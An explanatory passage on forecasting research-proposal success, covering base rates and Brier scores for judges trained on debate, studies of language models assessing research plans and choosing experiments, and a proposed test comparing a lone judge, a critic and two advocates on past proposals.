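Debate experiments usually offer one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge who practises on them might learn to say 80% when a particular argument is present and 20% when it isn't. At a foundation where the argument is just as informative but only one proposal in five is good, that judge's Brier score would be 0.16, the same as that of someone who ignored the argument and always said 20%. Adjusting for the base rate would change the judge's estimates to 50% and 6% and improve the score to 0.12.

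The factor of four may not carry over either. If applicants learn which arguments impress the officer, more of the bad proposals will come with those arguments.

Real judges may start with much weaker evidence than this. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models assess 1,099 research plans taken from ICLR submissions. Reviewers had rated the full papers' methods as clearly sound or clearly weak. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the weak ones. An approval was therefore only 1.24 times likelier for a sound plan, which would raise a 20% chance that a plan is sound to 24%. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved 36% of the sound plans and 20% of the weak ones. An approval would then raise the chance from 20% to 31%, but the models rejected nearly two thirds of the sound plans.

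The reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so it may be unfair to count some of the models' "errors" as errors. But on 327 plans that human experts judged without seeing the results, the models still approved 65% of the plans the experts considered unsound.

### The forecast and the decision

The officer approved the first project because she thought it had an 80% chance of success, but her decision should also depend on what the project costs and what success would be worth. Suppose a project costs $100,000. If success would be worth $1 million to the foundation, a 20% chance is enough, because the expected benefit is $200,000. If success would be worth only $110,000, even an 80% chance is too low. A limited budget can also rule out a worthwhile project.

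Reviewers thought that half of Kanke's sound experiments that missed their thresholds had still produced informative evidence, mostly against the idea being tested. The foundation may learn less from an experiment that is almost certain to pass than from one with an even chance.

Specialists can disagree about the forecast or about values. Baig and colleagues recorded why their researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. Later results could show whether a technique generalises, but not how much novelty is worth. The officer could ask her advocates to argue about the probability of a specific outcome, and leave the foundation to decide what that outcome is worth.

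Developers of AI research agents face the same shortage of places, because an agent can propose more experiments than they can run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used a language model to choose which experiments to run, and this raised an agent's average score on a set of research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729. The officer may likewise gain more from paying for a small trial than from another round of argument.

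### A test on past proposals

None of the experiments described so far compares a lone judge, a critic and two advocates on real proposals with known outcomes. A foundation with good records could do this as follows:

1. Collect old proposals and define success before anyone looks up what happened. Include rejected proposals that found money elsewhere, so that the sample isn't limited to the foundation's favourites.
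2. Remove names and results. Exclude judges who recognise a project, and use only AI models whose training ended before the outcome was known.
3. Have each judge read a proposal and state a probability. Then assign the judge at random to think alone for longer, to read a report from a critic who is free to agree, or to read a debate between two advocates with assigned sides. Everyone gets the documents that the critic and advocates cite.
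4. Ask for a second probability. Compare the Brier scores of the three groups with one another and with the score for always stating the overall success rate.
5. Use half of the proposals to fit a Platt scaling curve for each group, apply the curves to the other half, and compare the groups again.

The comparison with the overall success rate matters because, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 95% of the projects failed, someone who gave every project a 5% chance of success would score 0.05.

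If judges do better with debate than alone before the correction but not after it, the arguments only made them more cautious, and the foundation could get the same effect from a table of past results. If they still do better after the correction, the arguments helped them tell good projects from bad ones. The foundation should also repeat the test with a sample in which good proposals are as rare as they are among its applications.

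The main obstacle is that there are too few proposals. With 415 experiments, Kanke could measure the difference between two sets of forecasts only to within about 0.015 on the Brier score. A foundation with 40 past projects would learn very little unless the effect were very large, so several foundations might have to pool their records.

AI agents offer a cheaper way to start. In Kanke's study, it cost $15 to $24 on average to propose and run a set of five experiments. Researchers could have judges assess new proposals of this kind and then run all of them, including the ones the judges would have rejected. The judges couldn't remember the results, because the experiments wouldn't have been run yet. But a 45-minute machine learning experiment is very different from a two-year research project, so a foundation would still need to check the findings against its own records.
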